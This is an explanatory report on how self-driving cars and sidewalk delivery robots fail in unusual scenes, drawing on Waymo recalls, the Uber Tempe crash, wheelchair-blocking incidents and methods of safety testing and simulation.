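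Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned well to one side, which held the pickup at a constant angle to the tow truck and kept it from following in the tow truck's tracks. Since the pickup was facing backwards, the turned wheels were presumably its front wheels, which steer. A normal trailer also swings out on a bend, but unlike this pickup, it comes back into line when the road straightens.

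Waymo says in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software incorrectly predicted the pickup's movement because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo doesn't specify what the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer would, or that it would travel in the direction it was pointing. Either prediction would have implied that the lane ahead was about to clear.

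Most human drivers would also have been unsure where the pickup was going, so a competent one would have hung back, or moved into the lane on the right if it was free. The safe response required only some doubt about where the pickup would go, not an accurate prediction.

Two human drivers might also have judged the truck differently, whereas both Waymos had the same software flaw, as did all 444 vehicles covered by the recall. Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", which is probably right, but the cars' response to it wasn't random. Both Waymos known to have come up behind this pickup in its lane hit it. Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and finished on 12 January, a month before it filed the recall.

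### Planning: a flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio during extreme weather, as reported in Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The speed limit was 40 mph. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and Traffic Technology Today reports that it was recovered downstream four days later.

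In this case the software had recognised the hazard and had a suitable name for it, but it chose the wrong response. Waymo's filing describes the defect as a tendency to slow down for such water on faster roads but not stop, and gives no cause.

One plausible cause is a compromise between the danger of driving into deep water and the danger of stopping in a fast lane, which can lead to a collision from behind, as the crash on US 101 showed. Most water on a road is shallow enough to drive through, so slowing down is usually a sensible response. It helps very little in deep water, where even a slow car can float away.

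The possibility expressed by "potentially" in the filing should have weighed heavily in the car's decision. Suppose that driving into deep water is a thousand times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. If $p$ is the probability that the water is too deep, driving on has an expected harm of $1000p$, compared with 1 for stopping. The car should then stop whenever $p$ is above 0.1%. The factor of a thousand is illustrative, and it should be lower where stopping is itself dangerous. But with any similar figure, a car that cannot measure the water's depth should stay out of it.

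The right response is clearly to stop before the water and turn around or wait. Human drivers get this wrong too, and some of them drown.

Waymo's first remedy reduced its cars' chances of encountering floodwater but didn't change how they responded to it. On the day of the incident, the company began using weather controls and map changes to avoid places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA noted in its recall letter that the full remedy was still under development.

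### Memory: an officer behind passing traffic

Software needs memory at every stage of driving because some of what matters is out of sight at any moment. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The most detailed public account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which paraphrases Waymo's filing for recall 26E087.

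AutoSpies is an enthusiast site that often mocks its subjects, but Reuters gave the same basic account in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall applied to all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo had finished updating the software by the time it filed the recall on 19 November.

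A competent driver would have stayed put, because an officer's signal to stop remains in force until the officer changes it, even if a van passes between the officer and the driver. The driver would also have realised that the intersection might look empty only because the officers were holding traffic back or something was blocking the view.

AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the instruction, which is a reasonable guess. The software may instead have stored the instruction for too short a fixed time, or kept it but given more weight to the apparently clear road. Making every instruction permanent would create another problem. If the officer left and the traffic lights took over again, a car still waiting for the officer to release it would block the intersection. The software needs some way to distinguish a hidden officer from one who has left.

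Uber's software in Tempe also discarded information that was still true. When it gave Herzberg a new label, it erased her previous positions, even though the sensors had been following the same person throughout.

### Which of the scenes were unforeseen

Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The company also trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved into the car's path. But its software did not assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing the road, so the Tempe crash was a known but unhandled case.

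Waymo's software could detect potentially impassable water before the flood, so somebody at the company had thought about the danger. Traffic Technology Today also reports that on 4 April, 16 days before the car ended up in the creek, another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water elsewhere in San Antonio.

The towed pickup was probably an unforeseen case. Waymo's engineers obviously knew about tow trucks, but nothing in the company's accounts suggests they had considered a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned, sticking out into the next lane on a straight road.

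The officer case is harder to classify. Brooks had listed hand signals as an expected problem years earlier, but Waymo may never have listed the narrower situation of an officer who gives a signal and then disappears behind traffic. The classification depends on how finely one divides situations into kinds, as does the number of surprises engineers count in a log. Still, "known but unhandled" seems the better description, because passing vehicles must hide officers at busy intersections all the time, and anyone who tests hand signals there should expect it.

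By this count, only the towed pickup was a pogo stick problem in the strict sense, and that case caused the least damage. Four cases are too few to establish how common each kind is, especially since outsiders rarely learn which situations a company had listed before a failure. But they show that developers can have good reason to expect a scene that looks bizarre in a news report.

### Marcus's argument about outliers

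Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, argues that driving software fails in odd scenes because neural networks are good at interpolation (handling cases between their training examples) but poor at extrapolation (handling cases outside them). In the late 1990s he demonstrated this with small networks that learned to copy binary numbers from input to output. He trained them only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary. A person would have seen from these examples that the rule was to copy the number. The networks could copy even numbers they hadn't seen before but failed on odd ones, because they had never learned to produce a 1 in the last place.

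A network trained on ordinary traffic would likewise have no good basis for a decision once traffic stopped following its usual patterns. If this is the main reason automated cars fail in strange scenes, most of those failures should begin with something the software didn't recognise or understand because it was new.

The towed pickup fits this well, because the software apparently relied on a regularity in how towed vehicles move, and the pickup didn't follow it. But Waymo hasn't said whether the faulty prediction came from a trained network or a handwritten rule. A rule that towed vehicles follow the tow truck would have failed in the same way. People can also write rules that work only for the cases they had in mind, so this brittleness isn't unique to machine learning.

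The Tempe crash was only partly a failure to handle an unfamiliar scene. The software kept changing its label for Herzberg, and a person pushing a bicycle at night may well have been rare in its training data. But the NTSB attributes even the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. Engineers also chose to delete the tracking history, to assume that objects follow lanes and to hold back braking. Better recognition might have saved Herzberg, but so might keeping a record of where she had been, even if recognition had been no better.

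Uber's later tests don't show how much each fault contributed. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for jaywalking, and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it also labelled Herzberg correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the new rules from that of better recognition.

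Volvo's emergency braking system was far simpler than Uber's system and could not drive a route, but the simulations suggest that it would have avoided Herzberg or hit her at low speed. When the British research centre Thatcham tested the same model of car on a track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The scene was therefore not beyond the technology of the time.

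The other two cases fit less well. In San Antonio, the software identified the flood but lacked an adequate rule for what to do next. At the intersection, it interpreted the officer's signal correctly enough to obey it, then lost the context or gave it too little weight. Waymo's filings on its other repeated failures also point to conflicting priorities. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links the cars' trouble with school buses to a feature meant to keep them out of the buses' way, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes drives into freeway construction zones partly to the priority the software gave to avoiding other hazards.

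Marcus could reply that this takes his point too narrowly, because software that understood what deep water does to a car, or why an officer stops traffic, wouldn't need a separate rule for each situation. People do seem to have this kind of understanding. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls his first encounter with a Californian "rolling road block", in which a police car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it. He didn't know what it was, but he guessed that the officer didn't want anyone to pass, so he slowed down and stayed behind. A Waymo in the same situation tried to drive past.

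This broader argument is more persuasive as an account of what the software lacks, but much harder to test, because almost any mistake can count as a lack of understanding, even one that engineers can fix by adding a line to a list of rules. The narrower claim about outliers does make a prediction, but only one of the four cases, the towed pickup, clearly supports it. Recalls are also a one-sided sample, because companies don't file one when a car handles an outlier well.

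Hogan expects Waymo to solve such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". By Koopman's heavy-tail argument, this approach should work better for hidden officers and flooded roads than for oddly towed pickups.

The distinction between a missing rule and poor generalisation may also become less useful as companies adopt end-to-end learning. In an end-to-end system, a missing rule about floods is a shortage of examples in which the car stops for water, and Marcus's objection applies to planning as much as to recognition. But an alarm for unfamiliar objects would have helped the systems that failed here only a little. It might have gone off for the pickup, but the software had already correctly identified the flood and the officer.

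## Failures of robots on sidewalks and in public buildings

A delivery robot goes through the same steps as a robotaxi, from sensing to steering, but its collisions usually do less damage because it is small and slow. Coco Robotics' delivery robots reach about 5 mph, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. A 50-kilogram robot at that speed has about 125 joules of kinetic energy, while a two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000. More typically, a robot harms people by blocking their way, tripping them or leaving them trapped.

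In other respects a sidewalk is harder to navigate than a street. It has no lanes or signals, so the software can't assume that anyone will follow a predictable path. The robot passes within arm's reach of children, dogs and people in wheelchairs. Lichtenberg (2025) describes a talk in which a co-founder of Serve Robotics, another delivery company, mentioned exotic pets among the things that confuse its robots. Delivery robots also carry one meal at a time, so they can't easily earn back the cost of a robotaxi's sensors and have to use cheaper ones.

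Both kinds of machine tend to stop when in doubt. On a sidewalk two metres wide, the stationary robot may itself be the hazard.

### The freezing robot problem

To cross a crowded room, a robot usually forecasts where each person will be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids everyone. These forecasts quickly become uncertain. Suppose the robot's estimate of a person's sideways speed has a standard error of 0.3 metres per second. After five seconds, the standard error in position is 1.5 metres, so the robot must keep about 3 metres clear on either side of the forecast to be 95% sure of missing that person. In a busy cafeteria, these zones cover the whole floor. The robot then stands still or makes a pointless detour, although a person could easily walk through. Trautman and Krause (2010) set out to solve this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

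Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly, so better forecasts of each person, which several research groups tried, can't fully solve the problem. In his example, people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, leaving no gap wide enough for it, so it has to go round the whole row. A human would keep walking, and the people would move apart. The forecasts don't account for this because they describe what each person would do if the robot weren't there.

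### Expecting people to make room

Trautman's solution is to forecast the robot and the people together. His method begins with a separate forecast for each of them, in the form of probabilities for all the paths they might take. It multiplies these probabilities, then multiplies the result by a further factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1 - \alpha e^{-d/(2h^2)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the safety margin and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to $1-\alpha$ when they touch. This makes collisions improbable but still allows people to bend their paths to avoid one. The robot picks the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path and repeats the calculation.

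Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.99, so that a collision multiplies the probability by 0.01 or less. Two people are in the robot's way, and each is half as likely to step aside as to walk straight on. The robot is a twentieth as likely to take a long detour as to go straight. The combination in which the robot goes straight and both people step aside scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the detour and at most 0.01 for a collision, so the robot goes straight.

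*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, the robot completed 488 runs in which it had to cross six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe.

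| Forecasting method | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Jointly, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Jointly, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density, because the joint methods happened to run in thinner crowds than the separate method. It applies each joint method's failure rate at each density to the separate method's mix of densities. The adjusted figures are rough because some densities had only two or three runs. They still suggest that the better joint method halved the number of unsafe runs, whereas the raw figures show a cut of more than two-thirds.

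The robot with separate forecasts often crept along the walls to avoid the crowd, which required more precise steering than it could manage. A much simpler planner, which only drove straight ahead and slowed down for people, was always safe but stopped making progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where patrons stood almost shoulder to shoulder, the methods with separate forecasts and those with joint forecasts all failed consistently.

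Mutual avoidance also depends on people noticing the robot. The first version, a low platform with a camera and a laptop, was "nearly invisible" to patrons except in thin crowds. Trautman and colleagues built it up to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Unlike a delivery robot, it also had the help of overhead cameras that tracked the crowd and an operator who stayed within a few metres, whose presence probably affected how people moved.

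People who notice a robot may still not make room for it. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people, two at a time, build block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between their tables. The robot did more to avoid collisions than the people did. People gave way a little to the 227-kilogram robot used in Toulouse, but on average they moved slightly towards a collision with the 24.5-kilogram robot used in Michigan. They often ignored the smaller robot and reached around it to place a block, and it got stuck beside the tables. The researchers suspect that size made the difference, but the two groups also differed in age and culture.

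The same experiment included a robot that ignored people. The people and the robot together got more done with this method than with either of the two that modelled cooperation, and some participants found the robot more predictable. But the participants were adults who could walk round a machine moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. A robot that relies on others to avoid it would be a serious problem for someone who can't see it or can't step off the curb.

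Newer systems try to estimate which pedestrians will cooperate. In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer this from each pedestrian's recent path, and their robot keeps farther away from people who don't seem to be yielding. It also varies how many seconds ahead it plans, because planning too few makes it short-sighted and planning too many makes it freeze. They report half as many collisions as the best competing methods. However, the system was trained to recognise cooperation using simulated pedestrians, so it may not recognise a real person who would like to move aside but can't.

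Another approach is for the robot to start making room earlier. *Look Further* (2026) describes a robot for residential buildings that does this when a person is still eight metres away. This gives the person time to see what the robot is doing, provided there is a clear view down the corridor.

Freezing remains a problem even in small groups. In *CoopUQ* (2026), which tested pairs of robots in four indoor settings, the success rate fell from 100% with one pedestrian to 94% with two and 88% with three. Some robots hit a wall when people surrounded them. Others ran out of time as they slowed down or shuffled back and forth among the furniture. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) points out that dense crowds can also hide the landmarks a robot uses to locate itself, so it may become lost as well as stuck.

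### Robots that stopped in the wrong place

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman was crossing Forbes Avenue in Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair while a Starship Technologies delivery robot sat on the curb ramp on the far side. According to her account on the website of NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, the robot didn't move as the walk signal ran out, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She got out by forcing her chair up the curb. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported that day that the University of Pittsburgh had paused its tests of the robots. Earlier that month, according to The Spoon, another wheelchair user had said that a Starship robot blocked her on a sidewalk.

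The robot was waiting at the ramp to cross the street, as a person with a stroller might. Its developers obviously knew about curb ramps, since a wheeled robot needs them for the same reason a wheelchair does, but they had apparently not considered what would happen when both needed the same ramp. Starship changed the robots' routes to leave more space at crosswalks, and CBS News reported in *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* that tests would resume.

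On 12 September 2025, a Serve delivery robot in West Hollywood repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding his mobility scooter. He accelerated to get round it, the robot braked, and he ran into it. Serve said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way had "caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then detected someone very close and came to a full stop, which the company calls its "fail-safe state".

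Serve hasn't explained why the predictions were wrong. One possibility is that the robot and the scooter kept dodging to the same side, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. People get out of this by laughing, pointing or standing still, but neither the scooter nor the robot could do any of these very clearly. The sudden stop would have been harmless in front of a pedestrian who could stop just as quickly, but a scooter that is speeding up needs more room to stop.

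Stopping can be worse for the robot. In January 2026, a train in Miami hit and wrecked a Coco robot that was standing on the tracks, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*. Fleets can also cause problems that a single robot could not, as with the honking in Waymo's parking lot. On 31 August, a group of Coco robots clogged a sidewalk in Chicago. The company said an error had made them all change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

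### Glass, police tape and a spinning kick

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter. Two days later, a Coco robot broke the glass of another. Nobody was hurt in either crash. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that three sensors failed at the same time, which was unusual because the others normally catch what one misses.

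That reasoning depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If each misses an obstacle 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three will miss it once in a million times. But clear glass lets light through, so cameras and lasers can both miss it, and the combined failure rate could then be close to 1%. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects the weather contributed. Dirt and snow make the glass visible in winter, and rain washes it clean. One of his students is working on an ultrasonic sensor, since sound doesn't pass through glass.

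In the Coco crash, the dull light made the glass hard for the robot to detect. A remote operator chose to steer through the shelter to get round a post, so having a person involved did not prevent the crash. Coco has since told its operators never to go through bus shelters, and Serve's robots now slow down near them. These changes are sensible, but they apply only to bus shelters and won't help with a glass door.

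Kumar compares such failures to edge cases that developers of self-driving cars haven't yet modelled. That comparison is generous to the companies. "Known but unhandled" seems a better description, because bus shelters are everywhere in Chicago and his own university published research in 2025 on how robots can detect glass.

Other failures involve things that a robot may detect without recognizing what they mean. In 2022, according to 404 Media, a Serve robot drove under police tape at Hollywood High School, where officers were investigating a reported shooting that turned out to be a hoax. Police tape is flimsy and has a gap underneath, so it stops people only because they know what it means. Serve's robots have remote operators, so a person may have made the mistake.

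The fast-moving limbs of humanoid robots bring back some of the danger that small delivery robots avoid. In a case reported in June 2026, a humanoid robot at a martial arts show in Xinjiang, China, kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) reports that the child was not seriously hurt. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick, and that such shows use pre-programmed moves. According to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026), engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That may well be true, since a fixed routine can run perfectly without checking whether anyone is in the way, and a fence would have prevented the injury more reliably than better software.

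### Help and hindrance from passers-by

Many obstacles that stop a robot would take a person only a few seconds to deal with. *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, draws on five years of field studies of Starship delivery robots and self-driving shuttle buses. Trash bags blocked the delivery robots, and an abandoned shopping cart rolled slowly into one. Blowing leaves and two people chatting in the road can also cause trouble. Safety drivers on the shuttle buses moved parked bikes out of the way and pulled up grass that kept triggering the brakes, and they now carry grass clippers.

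A delivery robot has no safety driver on board, so a remote operator, a company crew or a passer-by has to help it. Pelikan and colleagues describe a maintenance worker who had to move a vehicle so a shuttle could get through. Most help is less visible because it consists of people stepping aside. A Chicago pedestrian quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Make Room for Robots* said of a delivery robot with bright headlights that "we instinctively got out of its way".

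No company appears to publish how often strangers free its robots, so outsiders can't tell how much the business depends on this help. The cafeteria experiment gives a rough idea of how much it helps when people step aside, since a robot designed to rely on this had about half as many unsafe runs. But Stratton and colleagues found that people walked faster when the robot took longer paths and, in Toulouse, took less direct routes when the robot moved faster. People around an efficient robot therefore lose part of the time it saves.

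Some people obstruct robots, often out of curiosity. When the cafeteria robot sensed an imminent collision, it turned on the spot to look for a way out. One patron worked this out and kept moving to stay in front of it. Other people are hostile. In *Attacks, tip-overs and traffic incidents reported involving food-delivery robots in U.S. cities*, Myers mentions robots that people have kicked or tipped over, and some arrests. Pedestrians can also exploit a cautious car by staying in front of it.

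### Permits, accessibility law and draft standards

By 2021, ten US states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws explicitly allowing sidewalk robots, according to a Starship executive in Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Legal pedestrian status lets a robot use the sidewalk but doesn't settle who steps aside, because human pedestrians have never needed a law for that. According to Issues in Science and Technology, right-of-way rules assume a person is in control, and there is no existing answer to how a robot should yield.

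Cities fill some of the gaps with permits. Los Angeles sets speed and weight limits and requires operators to share data. Chicago allows about 100 robots under a pilot programme that will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from their sidewalks.

The Americans with Disabilities Act also applies to public sidewalks. It is easier to enforce against a missing curb ramp than against a robot that blocks a ramp for two minutes and leaves before anyone can inspect it. Starship's robots continued to get in people's way after the Pittsburgh incident. Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, describes encountering one while walking with her guide dog (Girma, 2020). She hoped it would detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it did not move.

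The International Organization for Standardization is drafting ISO 4448, a series of standards for robots in pedestrian areas. The drafts cover standing aside for people, keeping a "shy distance" from them and reporting incidents. They have no direct legal force in the United States, but a city could make them a condition of its permits. The draft definition covers machines that travel without "visible human assistance", so it includes robots with a remote operator.

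A rule about standing aside would have dealt with the Pittsburgh case if it applied to robots waiting to cross. It would have helped less in West Hollywood, where the robot's attempt to give way caused the trouble. There may also be no room to keep a distance. On a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a wheelchair 80 centimetres wide leave 10 centimetres to spare. The robot would have to wait in a driveway or turn back, which it can only do if it detects the wheelchair early enough.

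### Missing incident data

Sidewalk robots aren't motor vehicles, so the federal crash reports behind the Waymo comparisons don't cover them. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the robot programme by mid-April 2026, and more than a thousand of them had also submitted incident reports. These include collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs, but they come from opponents of the programme, and nobody knows how many miles or encounters they represent. The city has also accepted complaints about the robots through its 311 line since December 2025.

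Coco says that the bus shelter crash was its first of this kind in more than a million miles. Under a Poisson model, one crash in a million miles gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles. The company's claim also covers only collisions with structures. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports a lawsuit by a woman who says a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her, and a New Jersey cyclist's plan to sue over another collision. Courts may establish what happened in these cases, but that won't show how often such collisions occur.

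Issues in Science and Technology urges cities to require incident reports and publish them. A count of incidents per mile would still hide some of the harm. Suppose 1% of a robot's encounters are with wheelchair users, and it blocks the person in one in ten of those encounters and in no others. Then 99.9% of its encounters go well, but a wheelchair user who meets it every day gets blocked about three times a month.

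## Searching for unforeseen cases before deployment

Developers learn from an incident report only after one of their vehicles has hurt or blocked somebody, so they also look for dangerous situations before release by analysing hazards on paper, driving test vehicles and simulating traffic. All of these methods can reveal unforeseen cases, but they differ in how much developers have to imagine beforehand.

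### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, classifies driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system might behave dangerously in them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. The examples in this table come from cases on American streets, not from the standard.

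| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a red light on a clear day | Area 2: a stopped school bus |
| Unknown | Area 4: a person with a disco ball, if the vision software copes | Area 3: a pickup towed backwards at an angle, before anyone had reported one |

Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. Discovering a dangerous situation moves it from unknown to known, and repairing the software then makes it no longer hazardous. The pogo stick problem mostly concerns the unknown hazardous area.

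*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's procedure. Developers specify the system, work out what dangerous things it might do and set a limit on the risk that may remain. They look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and change the design where necessary. They then test the known scenarios, gather evidence about the unknown ones and decide whether to release the system. If they release it, they monitor it in use.

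A limit on the total rate of failures makes it possible to gather evidence about unknown scenarios. The standard gives the example of an emergency brake that might stop a car for no reason, causing the car behind to run into it. The developer divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. The brake must go at least that far, on average, between false activations. A false activation during testing counts towards the total even if nobody had imagined what caused it.

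For a system that does all the driving, the same calculation requires an impractical number of test miles, as Kalra and Paddock found for road deaths. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published methods for reducing that number. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them, and none could fully replace road testing. Their worked example was the emergency brake, which is far simpler than a robotaxi.

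They also cite a draft ISO document on Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. It suggests that these cars need about as much test driving as current driver-assistance systems do. That looks more like a judgement about what companies can afford than a result of the calculation.

### Listing hazards and scenarios

A common way to list hazards is to combine every possible malfunction with every kind of traffic scene. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) cite a project that did this for one limited use of a driverless vehicle and produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Many were duplicates. A car might drift into the oncoming lane because it misjudged the lane markings, its position on the map or its own motion, but the danger is the same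 in each case.

Graubohm and colleagues start instead with the mistakes an observer could see the car make. The six main deviations are failing to accelerate, brake or turn when the car should, and doing each of these when it shouldn't. Across 200 scenes, these give experts 1,200 combinations to review, compared with 20,000 when the older method is used with 100 malfunctions.

Their method also relies less on imagination. The entry "fails to brake for a person in the crosswalk" covers a person on a pogo stick, whether the software mislabels the rider or wrongly predicts the next landing. But engineers wouldn't learn from it that hopping could cause the failure, and somebody still has to list the scenes. The six deviations also describe only the car's movements, so they would not have included Waymo's cars honking in a parking lot.

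Engineers then turn the scenes into tests. An entry in a scenario catalogue might be "another car cuts in", with ranges for parameters such as both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the weather. Six parameters with ten values each make a million tests, so engineers usually run only some of them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) provides a framework for such testing, but it covers only limited-access highways, not roads with crosswalks.

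Marko and colleagues count any combination that nobody has run as an "unknown scenario", even if somebody had thought of its elements. This category is wider than unforeseen cases, and computers are much better at searching it because they can combine known elements in ways that nobody has written down.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Koopman was the principal author of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020. Under the standard, which does not prescribe particular tests, the developer writes a safety case to justify releasing a vehicle. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For example, the claim that a car detects pedestrians might rest on narrower claims about children, wheelchair users and people in yellow raincoats, each with its own evidence.

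The standard contains long lists of things to consider, and the developer has to address the relevant ones or justify leaving them out. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The standard doesn't require a set mileage. The lists help with unforeseen cases because engineers at one company can learn from them about situations that surprised another company.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal errors in the safety case during testing and operation. If the safety case assumes that the car nearly always detects people in time, the company should count late detections, including harmless ones. A rising count would reveal a gap in the safety case even if nobody yet knew which kind of pedestrian the car was detecting late.

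A safety case can be thorough and still be wrong, because assessors are unlikely to notice that it omits a situation they have never thought of, such as a pickup being towed at an angle.

### Simulating rare failures

Simulation is cheaper and safer than driving, but unusual events are about as rare in a realistic simulation of ordinary traffic as they are on the road. The relative error of an estimated failure rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If a vehicle fails in one simulated run in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

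O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) derive the general formula in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The number of simulation runs needed is $N \approx 1/(P\varepsilon^2)$, where $P$ is the failure probability and $\varepsilon$ the relative error. Greater precision requires many more runs. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) notes that, by the same formula, measuring even a one-in-a-thousand event to within 1% takes 10 million runs.

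Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the estimated probability of failure in ordinary traffic and $N$ is the number of runs. The symbol $x_i$ stands for everything that varies in run $i$, such as the weather and what other people do. $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the vehicle fails in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of those conditions is $p(x_i)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the altered simulation. The ratio $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$ is the weight of the run, so a failure counts for less if the simulation made its conditions more common.

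For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one approach out of 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases and never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes the pedestrian step out in half of all runs. In 20,000 runs, the pedestrian steps out about 10,000 times and the car fails about 100 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. Its error is roughly 10%, about the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

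The correction works only if $q$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible under $p$, a condition that *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states explicitly. Otherwise the simulation never produces some of the failures it is supposed to count. But the correction can't fix errors in $p$ itself. A scene missing from the model of ordinary traffic has $p = 0$, so even if a tester adds it by hand and the car crashes in every run, each crash has a weight of zero and the estimate doesn't change.

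Testers rarely know in advance which conditions are dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues searched for them with the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous few per cent, makes similar conditions more common in the next batch, and repeats. They tested a driving system that used deep learning on a simulated highway, and measured danger by how close in time the car came to a collision. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

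O'Kelly and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on videos of people driving on real highways. They acknowledge that such data don't show how people interact with automated vehicles. People may well behave differently around these vehicles than around human drivers.

An error in the simulation's model of people carries over directly to the predicted failure rate. If pedestrians actually stepped out from behind the van once in 1,000 approaches instead of once in 10,000, the car would fail ten times as often as predicted. Running the simulation for longer would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

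### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail, which is often more useful to an engineer who has to fix the system than the failure rate that importance sampling estimates. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes its use on a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. A search program controls the random events in a simulation and learns by trial and error to find the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. The program needs no information about how the system under test works.

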